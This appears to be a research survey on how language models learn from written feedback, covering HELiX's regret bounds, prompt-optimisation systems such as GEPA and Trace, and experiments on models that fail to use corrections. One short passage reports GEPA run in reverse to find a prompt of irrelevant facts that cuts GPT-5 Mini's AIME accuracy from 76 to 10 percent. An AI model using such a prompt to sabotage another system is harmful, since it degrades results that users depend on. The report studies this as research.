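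A trained language model rarely has to guess blindly, as someone might at a lock. If it gets each of five steps right 80 percent of the time, independently, it completes the whole solution in about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would then receive a bare reward for a correct solution after about three tries. Song and colleagues note that learning from a bare reward becomes extremely inefficient when the model can't yet solve the task. The figure of 100,000 describes the extreme case, in which an agent has no idea which steps are plausible.

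### Comments that reveal the reward

Proposition 1 in Xu and colleagues' paper is more general than the examples. It applies to discriminative feedback, which means that whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the comments on that action help to tell them apart. Formally, there must be a constant C such that

|r(a, η) − r(a, η′)|² ≤ C × D(a, η, η′)

for every action and every pair of hypotheses. The proposition states that the transfer eluder dimension, with the penalties multiplied by C, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. In other words, such comments are no harder to learn from than the rewards themselves.

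The proof uses the inequality to show that two hypotheses that both fit the past comments must also agree closely on the past rewards. An action that is still uncertain after the comments would therefore also be uncertain after the rewards, so the comments cannot allow a longer run of surprises than the rewards do. The result also makes practical sense, because an agent could use a language model to extract the score from each comment and then run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the scores.

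The proposition does not imply that comments will be better than rewards. For example, the comment "You've received a reward of 0.7" is discriminative, but an agent learns the same thing from it as from the number alone.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) describes an earlier setting in which the agent never sees its reward, which is 0 or 1, but receives other data related to it, such as an image of the reward. The agent has to learn to decode the reward from these data. Xu and colleagues observe that this approach treats everything else in the feedback as a distraction. Learning from language feedback also covers comments that help without revealing the reward. For example, a teacher who names the best film for a user tells the agent what to recommend, but not how much the user would enjoy any of the other films.

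### How HELiX chooses an action

Xu and colleagues designed HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), an algorithm that learns by eliminating hypotheses. An earlier version of the paper, *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, called the algorithm LLF-UCB, after the upper confidence bound (UCB) methods for bandit problems it is based on.

HELiX starts with a random action. In every later round it does the following:

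1. It reads the latest comment and calculates the average penalty of each hypothesis over all the comments so far.
2. It keeps the hypotheses whose average is close to the lowest and discards the rest.
3. It checks whether some action is best under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes that action.
4. If not, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

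Researchers call the last step optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent earns a high reward if the promising hypothesis is right, and otherwise the comments on its action should help to show that the hypothesis is wrong. The agreement check in step 3 lets the agent stop exploring once more information could not change its choice.

Theorem 1 states that, under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX after T rounds is at most of the order of

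T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a very large set of hypotheses adds little to the bound. The effect of the dimension is also smaller than the table might suggest. Reducing it from 100,000 to 50 lowers √d from about 316 to about 7.

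The proof tracks how much the remaining hypotheses disagree with the truth about the action HELiX has chosen. Since HELiX acts on the most promising hypothesis, its loss in a round cannot exceed this disagreement, as long as the true hypothesis has not been discarded. Large disagreements can occur only a limited number of times, because the dimension limits how many actions can remain uncertain. The rest of the proof shows that HELiX is very unlikely to discard the true hypothesis.

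With regret of order T^(3/4), the average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Standard bandit algorithms that see the reward achieve regret of order T^(1/2), so halving the average loss takes only four times as many. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to how little they assume about the verifier. Their Theorem 3 gives the faster rate when a known formula turns each comment into a score and the penalty is the squared difference between that score and the one the hypothesis predicts.

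Both theorems concern the number of rounds of feedback, not computing time. Checking every hypothesis in a large set could take far too long, even if very few comments were enough to find the true one.

### HELiX with a language model

To make the algorithm practical, Xu and colleagues had a language model approximate each step. In one call, the model proposes N hypotheses that fit the comments so far and the best action under each. The same model or another one then scores every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1, producing an N-by-N matrix of scores.

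The matrix below is an invented example for the treasure hunt. The agent stands in a room with doors to the north, east and south, and has three hypotheses about where the treasure is.

| Hypothesis | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasure is to the north-east | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The treasure is directly east | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The treasure is to the south-east | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

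East has the highest score in every row, although it ties with north in the top row and with south in the bottom row, so HELiX goes east without exploring further.

If the model had scored east at only 0.4 in the bottom row, perhaps because a wall blocks that route, south would be the only best action there, and no door would be best in all three rows. HELiX would then look for the highest score in the whole matrix. Three cells contain 1.0, and the tie-breaking rule favours hypotheses and actions that the model proposed earlier, so HELiX would go north.

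In this version, the agreement check matters only when scores tie. An action that is best in every row also has the highest score in the whole matrix, so the optimistic step would choose it anyway unless another action had the same score. In the original matrix, an agent without the check would go north, because north comes first among the cells that score 1.0.

Ties are probably common. The scoring prompt has the model rate whether each action is "aligned with the hypothesis", so an action usually scores close to 1.0 under the hypothesis that produced it. A hypothesis with a small predicted reward can then score as highly as one with a large predicted reward. This weakens the optimistic step, which is supposed to favour the larger reward.

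Xu and colleagues also tested a variant that partly addresses the problem. The model proposes some random actions as well, and the program subtracts their average score under each hypothesis. A vague hypothesis such as "fire a shot anywhere on the map" gives every action a similar score, so little remains after the subtraction. A specific one, such as firing along the edge, still favours certain actions.

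### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which Anthropic released in 2024. In their version of Battleship, the agent has 20 turns to sink three hidden ships, which occupy five, four and three cells. After each shot, it learns whether it hit a ship and which type, and receives an updated map. The researchers used 20 layouts of this game. In Minesweeper, the agent has 20 turns to uncover every safe cell of a grid without hitting a mine, and each uncovered cell shows how many of its neighbours contain mines.

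A hidden reward measured progress in both games. For example, a hit that did not sink the ship earned 0.5 points in Battleship, and choosing a safe cell earned 0.2 in Minesweeper.

HELiX was compared with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Here the chain-of-thought model produced one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX collected more reward in both games, and the gap was large in Minesweeper, where gathering information is essential. It also did better than a version without the agreement check. The variant with random actions scored highest.

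HELiX also used much more computation than chain-of-thought prompting. With three hypotheses per turn, it processed about 2.8 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in Battleship, compared with 0.7 million for chain-of-thought prompting. In Minesweeper it processed 3.7 times as many. Xu and colleagues note that this is less than the ninefold increase one might expect from scoring nine pairs of hypotheses and actions, partly because better play ends a game sooner. Some of the improvement could still come from the extra computation rather than from how HELiX explores.

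These experiments are evidence that the algorithm works, but not that words teach faster than rewards, because every agent received the same text and none had to learn from scores alone. The games also differ from the theory, in which an action always has the same value, whereas in Battleship a shot that hits a ship is useless if the agent repeats it. The results come from a single model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and a newer model might explore well enough with simpler prompting.

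### The assumptions in practice

The guarantees depend on a verifier that judges hypotheses correctly on average, but the language-model version of HELiX has no separate verifier. It relies on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the comments. In one published example from Battleship, the model considered where "a 2-cell ship" might be, although Xu and colleagues describe a game with no ship of that size. In another, it had hit three cells of one ship in a horizontal row but still proposed that the ship might extend downwards. A separate check against the rules and earlier hits could have rejected both ideas.

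Xu and colleagues annotated ten Battleship games by hand to see how often such errors mattered. The true hypothesis was among the model's proposals in about 96 percent of steps. This is encouraging because HELiX can tolerate bad hypotheses if a good one is present. But the result comes from a game where feedback is accurate and takes only a few forms. Comments from people are less regular, and a model may also misuse an accurate, clear comment.

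The theory is still useful when there are small errors, but it no longer guarantees that the average loss will shrink to zero. If the agent's estimate of the reward under each hypothesis can be off by δ, the bound on regret grows by up to 2δ per round. An error of 0.05 can therefore add as much as 100 points to the bound over 1,000 rounds, in which a perfect agent could earn at most 1,000. If the verifier's average penalty for the true hypothesis can be too high by Δ, the bound grows by on the order of √Δ per round.

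Nobody can calculate the transfer eluder dimension for an actual language model, because that would require knowing every hypothesis the model might consider and the penalty it would give each one after every possible comment. Researchers can use the dimension to explain why one kind of feedback should be better than another in a simplified problem, but not to predict how many comments a given model will need to learn a task.

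A high dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard, either. If the teacher names the best action but reveals nothing about the value of the others, their rewards can remain uncertain forever and the dimension can be infinite. Yet the agent can solve the problem at once by doing what the teacher said. The dimension is also infinite in the coin game, because the replies "match" and "miss" never separate 0.1 from 0.5 under the verifier described above, and these hypotheses disagree about how often a guess of heads will succeed. But tails is at least as good as heads for all three coins, so HELiX's agreement check would lead it to guess tails from its second round on.

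The ordinary eluder dimension can also exaggerate the difficulty of a problem, so the comparison with rewards needs the same caution. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that this dimension can be exponentially large even when the reward depends on a single ReLU neuron, one of the basic units of a neural network, and that a different algorithm can do better than the dimension suggests. The gap between the dimensions for rewards and comments may therefore overstate how much an agent would gain from comments. The lock example avoids this problem because its combinations can be counted directly.

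A tighter theory would need a lower bound, meaning a proof that no algorithm can learn with less feedback than a stated amount. Xu and colleagues leave this open and suggest measuring how much information the comments contain about the best action, instead of about all the rewards. The precision of such a measure may be limited. In *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a general class of decision problems with hidden rewards, no reasonable measure of complexity can close the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Their result may not carry over directly, because their agent knows how likely each observation is under every candidate explanation, whereas an agent learning from language feedback has only its verifier.

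## The view that models already learn from feedback in the prompt

On this view, in-context updating is already a practical way for agents to learn from comments. It works with commercial models whose weights users cannot change, a single comment can be enough, and people can read the text that caused the change. The evidence comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 with simple feedback loops, and from newer systems that use comments to rewrite an agent's instructions.

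### The basic loop

In the simplest version, a program adds each attempt and comment to a running history, and the model tries again with that history in its prompt.

Nie and colleagues tested this loop in the summer of 2023 on the function-minimising task that later became part of LLF-Bench, here with two input numbers. Each prompt listed the model's earlier inputs and the resulting outputs, followed by one of three kinds of feedback:

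- no comment, so that the model had only the history
- a non-directional comment, which named the input to change but not whether to raise or lower it
- a directional comment, which conveyed the gradient and therefore which way to move

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on minimizing four functions, with 10 trials of up to 10 steps. Given only the history, GPT-4 could gradually lower the output, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum. Comments helped both models, and even the less informative ones helped GPT-4. With comments, the models' final answers were about as close to the minimum as those of stochastic gradient descent, a standard numerical method, although it used a small, fixed step size.

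This is a small experiment with models that are now obsolete, but it has a good control. The agents without comments had just as many attempts and otherwise almost identical prompts, so extra retries cannot explain the difference.

Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher with a second call to the same model, which was given the past inputs and outputs and asked which change in the input would affect the output most. The resulting advice was less useful than the true gradient but clearly better than no advice. The model could therefore get some of the benefit of a directional comment from the scores, if it used an extra step to analyse them.

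### Lessons kept between attempts

A full history of attempts soon becomes long and repetitive. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead has the model write a short lesson after a failed attempt and puts that lesson in the prompt for the next attempt. After a faulty haiku, for example, the lesson might be to count the syllables of every word before submitting a line. According to Tayal and colleagues, Reflexion reached 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

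This is repair, since the agent retries the same problem. Later systems were designed to carry lessons over to new problems. ExpeL extracts general insights by comparing successful and failed attempts, and Voyager, a Minecraft agent, builds a library of working programs to reuse.

In these systems, the model often writes its own feedback, which limits what it can learn. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the model's blind spots, and that reflecting doesn't give the model facts it lacks. Test or search results can supply the missing information, but the model may still misidentify the cause of an error when the error message is accurate.

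Agents that store experience now do very well on ALFWorld, the household game that LLF-Bench adapts. *SkillMAS* (2026) lists success rates of 43.3 percent for a language model used directly and 94.0 percent for its own system, which develops a collection of skills. These figures come from different set-ups and from the ordinary game, without LLF-Bench's comments. The tasks are therefore no longer hard for a well-equipped agent, but the figures don't measure how much of the progress is due to feedback. *ReflexGrad* (2025) criticises papers on language-model agents for often reporting one number from one model and one run, which makes it unclear whether a gain comes from the method or from extra computation.

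### Editing a prompt or a program

Comments can also change the instructions an agent works from. In their poem experiment, Nie and colleagues had one model write poems without seeing its past mistakes. A second model read the history of instructions, poems and comments, and rewrote the first model's instructions to try to improve them. The program kept the new instructions only if they led to rewards at least as high as the old ones did.

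The four tasks required lines of 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables, and each agent had 10 rounds. The two-model system improved reliably, while Reflexion, which accepts every revision, had no protection against getting worse. Because this experiment compared agents rather than kinds of comment, it provides little evidence on whether directional comments help with poems. The steady improvement also came partly from the selection step, which rejects most changes for the worse. That step needs the numeric reward, which an agent in a strict LLF setting would not have.

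*You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes three other methods from this period that also edit text in response to results. OPRO shows a model its earlier proposals and asks for better ones. ProTeGi has a model write a "gradient", a description of how a prompt should change, and TextGrad extends this idea to other kinds of text.

Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) applied the approach to whole programs in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*. The developer marks the parts a model may change, such as a prompt, a numerical setting or a function's code. Their software, Trace, then records the steps that lead from those parts to the output, and the model receives this record with the comment.

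One of their examples is a short calculation that starts with x = −1. A step described only as "negative scaling" turns this into 2. The program adds 1 to get 3, then multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The comment is "Output should be larger." A model needs the record of these steps to determine whether to raise or lower x. From the record, it can infer that a more negative x should make both factors larger. If the scaling step multiplies by −2, changing x to −2 gives 4 × 5 = 20.

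Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan tested this on 30 randomly generated problems of the same type, in which the comments indicated only whether the output should be larger or smaller. A model given the record and the comments did as well as Adam, a widely used numerical optimisation method, while one given only the comments struggled. Accurate comments may therefore be of little use to an agent that cannot connect them to anything it controls.

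They also used Trace on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. Starting from an agent that wrote out its reasoning, Trace revised both the prompt and the code around it, which raised accuracy from 70.4 to 78.6 percent. An optimiser that could change only the prompt reached 71.6 percent. Nearly all the gain came from algorithmic tasks. Answers had to be in the right format to count, and Trace could edit the function that extracts the answer, so some of the improvement may be better formatting.

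### The few scores on LLF-Bench tasks

Trace also provides one of the few published results on LLF-Bench. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan used three of the 50 Meta-World tasks: reaching a position, pushing an object, and picking an object up and placing it. GPT-4 wrote a Python program to control the robot arm, rather than steering it directly, and revised the program after each episode.

Each episode lasted at most 10 steps. At every step the simulator returned the positions of the arm and the goal along with LLF-Bench's advice, and Trace recorded the whole sequence. The final comment indicated whether the arm had succeeded. All training episodes began from the same position, but the researchers tested each program from 10 others. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

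Trace did best when it also kept a memory of earlier programs and comments, and it learned working controllers within a few dozen episodes. OPRO solved the reaching task at first but got worse with further revisions. On the pushing task, OPRO did about as well as Trace without the memory. When the researchers hid the execution record, performance fell considerably and became less stable. They published the success rates as curves, not exact figures.

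A program that had merely stored one successful movement would have failed from the new starting positions, so the experiment tested more than repair. But because it did not include a version without LLF-Bench's advice, it shows the value of the execution record more clearly than the value of the advice.

Very few scores on the benchmark exist beyond those in its public repository and Nie and colleagues' tests of the function and poem tasks. The same small group of researchers created the benchmark and ran these experiments. No outside team appears to have published results for newer models on all eight problem sets, so most of the recent evidence for in-context updating comes from other tasks.

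### GEPA and reinforcement learning

The best-known recent system is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed to improve the prompts of agents that call a language model several times. It repeats the following steps:

1. It selects one of the sets of prompts found so far and runs the agent on three training examples.
2. A program scores each attempt and comments on it. For a question that requires searching Wikipedia, for example, the comment lists the relevant documents that the agent failed to find.
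3. A language model reads the current prompt, the agent's work, the scores and the comments, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The agent tries the same three examples again. If its average score improves, GEPA tests the new prompts on a larger validation set and adds them to the pool.

GEPA may revise any set of prompts that does best on at least one validation example, not only the set with the highest average score, unless other sets make it redundant. A set that answers fewer questions overall may still solve some that the highest-scoring set gets wrong, and later revisions can build on what it does well.

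One of GEPA's starting prompts was a single-sentence instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA used comments about particular missing documents to expand this into a page of advice for new questions. One piece of advice was that if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

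Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on six tests, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, as the starting point for both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. HotpotQA and HoVer require several rounds of searching Wikipedia. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its answer. In PUPA, an agent must get help from an untrusted model without revealing personal information. The other two tests contain mathematics problems. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each test.

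| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

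GEPA beat GRPO by about six points on average and used roughly a sixth as many attempts. Agrawal and colleagues also report up to 35 times fewer attempts, but this counts only those GEPA needed to find its best prompt (678 on IFBench). GEPA used most of its attempts to compare candidate prompts on the validation set. Before reaching its best result, it learned from comments on only 79 to 737 attempts per task.

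The advantage was largest on the two search tasks, where the comments named the missing documents. On LiveBench-Math, a test of about 123 questions, the gap was worth less than one question. GRPO did clearly better on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition. Perhaps written advice helps less in mathematics, where the task is already clear and the hard part is carrying out the reasoning.

IFBench is a harder test of carry-over than the other benchmarks because its constraints do not appear in the training examples. On IFBench, GEPA improved on the original prompts by less than two points with Qwen3 8B and by about five with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A GEPA variant that combines prompts from different candidates scored 28.23 with Qwen3 8B, lower than the original prompts.

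The comparison doesn't show that prompts are generally better than weight updates. GRPO used only scores, while GEPA also used comments based on privileged information, and a training method that used the same comments might have done better. In most of the tests, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. Someone who already has useful comments and can run only a few thousand attempts still has good reason to try GEPA first.

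Lessons in a prompt can also help a different model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose from 53.03 to 62.03. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself raised the score to 65.22. Weight changes cannot be copied into an unrelated model in this way.

A smaller experiment used comments to supply knowledge that the model probably lacked. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write code for a new type of AMD chip, and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware each program used. An agent that revised its code up to 10 times in response to compiler errors and performance data averaged 4.25 percent. Giving the agent relevant passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33 percent. GEPA, whose feedback could include manual passages selected according to the error, reached 30.52 percent. It practised on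 the same problems it was graded on, but the original agent still averaged 26.85 percent when it used one of GEPA's prompts for every problem. The comments seem to have helped most when they combined the error with an explanation the model could not have worked out from the error alone.

### Comments or search?

GEPA and similar systems generate many prompts and keep the best. Some of those prompts would be better than the original by luck, even if the feedback were useless. The gains might therefore come from the search, just as retrying can eventually produce a correct answer.

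With GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA and the other prompt optimisers roughly the same number of attempts. GEPA improved the average score by 12.19 points, compared with 6.11 for TextGrad and 3.27 for Trace, so the size of the search cannot explain its lead. The comments alone cannot explain it either, because TextGrad and Trace received almost the same ones.

Agrawal and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which candidate GEPA revises, using four of the tasks and Qwen3 8B. GEPA's own rule improved the score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the candidate with the highest average and 5.11 for choosing among the top four. About half of the improvement therefore depended on the selection rule. All three versions used written feedback, so this experiment cannot show what would have happened without it.

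But a simpler search can do about as well. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) kept only the best version found so far, together with the comments on all earlier attempts. A new version replaced the best one if it won a direct comparison between the two. On the same four tasks, this method averaged 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3 8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini. Keeping all the past comments may make up for a simpler way of choosing candidates.

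Lee and colleagues also removed or altered the comments, but their task was designing drug-like molecules. A simulation estimated how strongly each molecule would bind to one of six proteins, and the score also reflected how suitable the molecule was as a drug. The comments described the molecule's chemical properties, gave details of the simulated binding and compared the molecule with known compounds.

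| Feedback in the molecule task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.908 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.168 |
| None, keeping the best of many separate attempts | 8.127 |
| Comments that belonged to other molecules | 7.805 |

This is the best evidence here that search alone doesn't explain the improvement. Searching without comments produced much worse molecules than searching with them, and searching with shuffled comments produced worse molecules still. When a language model had to judge whether new molecules followed the real comments or shuffled ones, it chose the real ones in 81 percent of 400 comparisons.

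The benefit ranged from about 0.5 points on one protein to 4.4 on another. The results are also quite noisy. For two of the three proteins in a further test, shuffling a quarter of the comments hurt more than shuffling half of them. The comments also included numerical results from the simulation, whereas the agents without comments learned at most which of two molecules was better. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the numbers rather than the explanations.

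The evidence is less favourable for prompts. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise a prompt over 10 rounds. In each round, the model answered three practice questions, compared its answers with the correct ones and rewrote the prompt. They then repeated the experiment, presenting wrong answers as correct. They tested the resulting prompts on difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations.

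False answers did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks. With 30 runs per condition, the main comparison had about a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Leaving out the answers did reduce accuracy on the liar puzzles. Even a wrong answer can show what an acceptable answer looks like. Melcer and colleagues think the process mainly taught the model general habits, such as reasoning step by step or using the right format, and rarely taught it anything specific to individual questions.

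In one case, a false comment helped. A critic model wrote that all three characters in a puzzle told the truth, although the puzzle did not contain enough information to determine this for one of them. The resulting prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early and a false statement that these puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy still rose, because "unknown" was rarely the right answer.

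Melcer and colleagues also found direct support for the search explanation. On the liar puzzles, writing five new prompts per round and keeping the best one, if it beat the old prompt, worked significantly better than accepting every revision. Writing only one new prompt and keeping it if it beat the old one was not significantly better, so the benefit in this case came mainly from having more candidates to choose from. But on the puzzles and the arithmetic, practice questions with feedback produced better prompts than simply asking the model to improve its instructions.

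Small changes in a prompt can have large effects unrelated to learning the task. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics. A prompt with a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 percent. The model could still do the mathematics, but it ended most of its answers by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. An optimiser that fixed such a fault would raise accuracy sharply without teaching the model any mathematics.

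The two sets of experiments may have had different results because their comments contained different kinds of information. In the molecule task, the comments described the object that the model was about to change and included facts that the model could not have known. Melcer and colleagues used general reasoning problems, in which knowing the correct answer to one puzzle helps little with the next. GEPA's search tasks are probably closer to the molecule task, since the comments identify the documents the agent needs and the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of omission. Testing this would require running GEPA on the search tasks with shuffled comments and the same number of candidates.

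Results may also depend on how a developer sets up the feedback loop. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) identifies three choices: the prompt or program to start from, how many steps of each attempt to show the model, and how many attempts to combine before a revision. It argues that researchers have hardly explored these choices. A model that fails to improve in one loop might therefore improve in another, even with the same comments.

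## The view that models resist correction

On this view, language models can benefit from feedback but still leave much of it unused, and they tend to keep a wrong answer even when a teacher has clearly explained the mistake. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment behind this view in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*. They accept that feedback helps and ask how close models come to using all of it. Their experiment tests only repair, since the model always retries the question it got wrong.

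### Ten attempts with a well-informed teacher

A "solver" model answers a question and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a feedback model comments on the mistake. The feedback model has the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again with all its earlier answers and the comments on them in its prompt. This continues until the solver is right or has used up ten rounds. Once the solver has answered a question correctly, that question stays counted as correct, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

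The solvers were three open models from Meta (Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They worked on nine tasks:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro)
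- difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA)
- multiplication of two five-digit numbers
- the same multiplication with the numbers read in base 16, so that 69837 × 17635 gives 9A3BDDD63

Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. The most basic was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle level, the model solving the problem saw the correct answer and wrote a comment for its own next attempt. For the richest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment.

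The feedback model was prompted to identify the faulty step or explain how to proceed without revealing the answer, and a filter replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it still appeared in the comments. In ordinary multiplication, the filter also removed the partial products, because the solver could otherwise have found the answer just by adding them up.

### Richer comments and the target accuracy

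Richer feedback helped on every task. The table shows how much better the Llama models did, in percentage points after the last round, with GPT-4.1 mini's comments than with only the word "wrong".

| Solver | Gain on AIME | Gain on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Maverick went from solving 14 to solving 22. The gain is still good evidence that the content of the comments mattered, because the solver had the same number of attempts in both conditions.

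Even so, every solver finished below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the score of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback it received. They don't give a formula, but they refer to their classification of the remaining errors, which separates solver failures from feedback failures. The target is presumably the final score plus the share of problems missed through the solver's own failures. Suppose a model has solved 80 of 100 problems after ten rounds. If it ignored good feedback on 13 of the other 20, and the remaining 7 had misleading comments or some other fault, the target would be 93 percent.

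Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME, the best models ended 15 to 25 percent below the target, or about five to seven problems. On GPQA, they ended 3 to 8 percent below it. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got more than 20 percent of the base-16 problems right.

The slowdown alone is weak evidence of resistance, because the solver retries only the questions it got wrong. Those that are easy to correct drop out in the first rounds, and the difficult ones remain. The case for resistance rests on the errors left after the last round. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors made by Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The table gives the percentage of errors in the two main classes, and the few others had different causes.

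| Task | Resistance, without extended thinking | Resistance, with extended thinking | Faulty feedback, without extended thinking | Faulty feedback, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | 100 | 85.7 | 0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

Some of these percentages come from a handful of questions. For example, 85.7 and 14.3 percent match six errors and one error out of seven. Two people labelled a sample of errors by hand, and o4-mini agreed with them in 96 percent of cases, so the labels seem consistent. But if the target depends on the same labels, the gap below the target and the high share of resistance are largely the same finding.

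The larger problem is that Jiang and colleagues define "resistance" broadly, as any failure to correctly incorporate clear and accurate feedback. This covers a model that ignores a comment, but also one that accepts the comment and then makes another mistake. In the base-16 task, the filter hid only the final sum, so a solver could have copied the partial products and added them up. A model that cannot add reliably in base 16 would fail even if it accepted the feedback. On TriviaQA, a hint about a name is of little use to a model that never learned the name.

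### Repeating a rejected option

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem. If a question has four options and the solver never repeats one that the teacher has rejected, it must be right by the fourth attempt. It only has to remember which options were wrong, and doesn't need to know the subject or understand the explanation. MMLU Pro questions have up to ten options, so ten attempts are enough there.

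Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to the same one or two options round after round. They had worried that models would instead try each letter in turn, which would have made the multiple-choice tasks useless.

Someone who guessed at random among four options, and forgot every rejected answer, would still find the right one within ten attempts about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). When told only that its answers were wrong, Llama 4 Maverick finished at about 86 percent on GPQA. Because it got many questions right on the first attempt, it must have done considerably worse than random guessing on the rest. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments as feedback, it reached 96.5 percent.

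Jiang and colleagues identified the hardest questions by having Llama 3.3 answer each one 100 times without feedback. On 58 of the 198 GPQA questions, it was right at most about a tenth of the time. After rounds of feedback it had solved 81 percent of these, compared with the guesser's 94 percent. On TriviaQA, which has no options to choose from, accuracy on the equivalent group rose from 4 to 75 percent. Feedback therefore corrected most of the errors that the model would otherwise have repeated, but the model still failed to use the simplest information in it.

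A solver might be right to repeat its answer if the teacher is wrong. In one published example of resistance, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini replied with a long comment about looking for the crop that came first but never said plainly that wheat was wrong, and Scout chose wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key is doubtful.

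Faulty answer keys probably explain only a small part of the failures. They would cause different models to fail on the same questions, which happened fairly rarely. On GPQA, the three Llama models failed on 29 different questions in total, but all three failed on only 2 of these. In five-digit multiplication, all three failed on 1 of 141. The overlap was larger on MMLU (11 of 55), which includes the crop question, and on AIME (5 of 14).

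### Making the solver try something new

Jiang and colleagues ran most solvers at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. This could make repetition more common, so they tried raising the temperature by 0.15 in each round. The answers of Llama 4 Scout and Maverick became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved, because many other wrong answers were possible.

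A stricter method worked better. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, and a program removed any that matched an earlier, rejected answer and picked one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, it picked one of those. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, which supports the idea that repetition is part of the problem. But part of the gain comes from the program keeping track of rejected answers so that the model doesn't have to.

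The scores still fell short of the target. On a question with four options, the program would guarantee success by the fourth attempt as long as each batch of 25 answers included at least one new one. A multiple-choice question that stayed unsolved for ten rounds therefore suggests that the solver produced batches in which all 25 answers were options already rejected, unless some of its output contained no readable answer. On open questions, a new answer can also be wrong, so the remaining failures could simply be hard problems.

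### The search for a cause

Jiang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that models are harder to correct when they are confident. In their first analysis, they measured confidence by the average probability that the solver gave to each token of its first answer. This predicted well whether the first answer was right, but not how much the model would improve with feedback.

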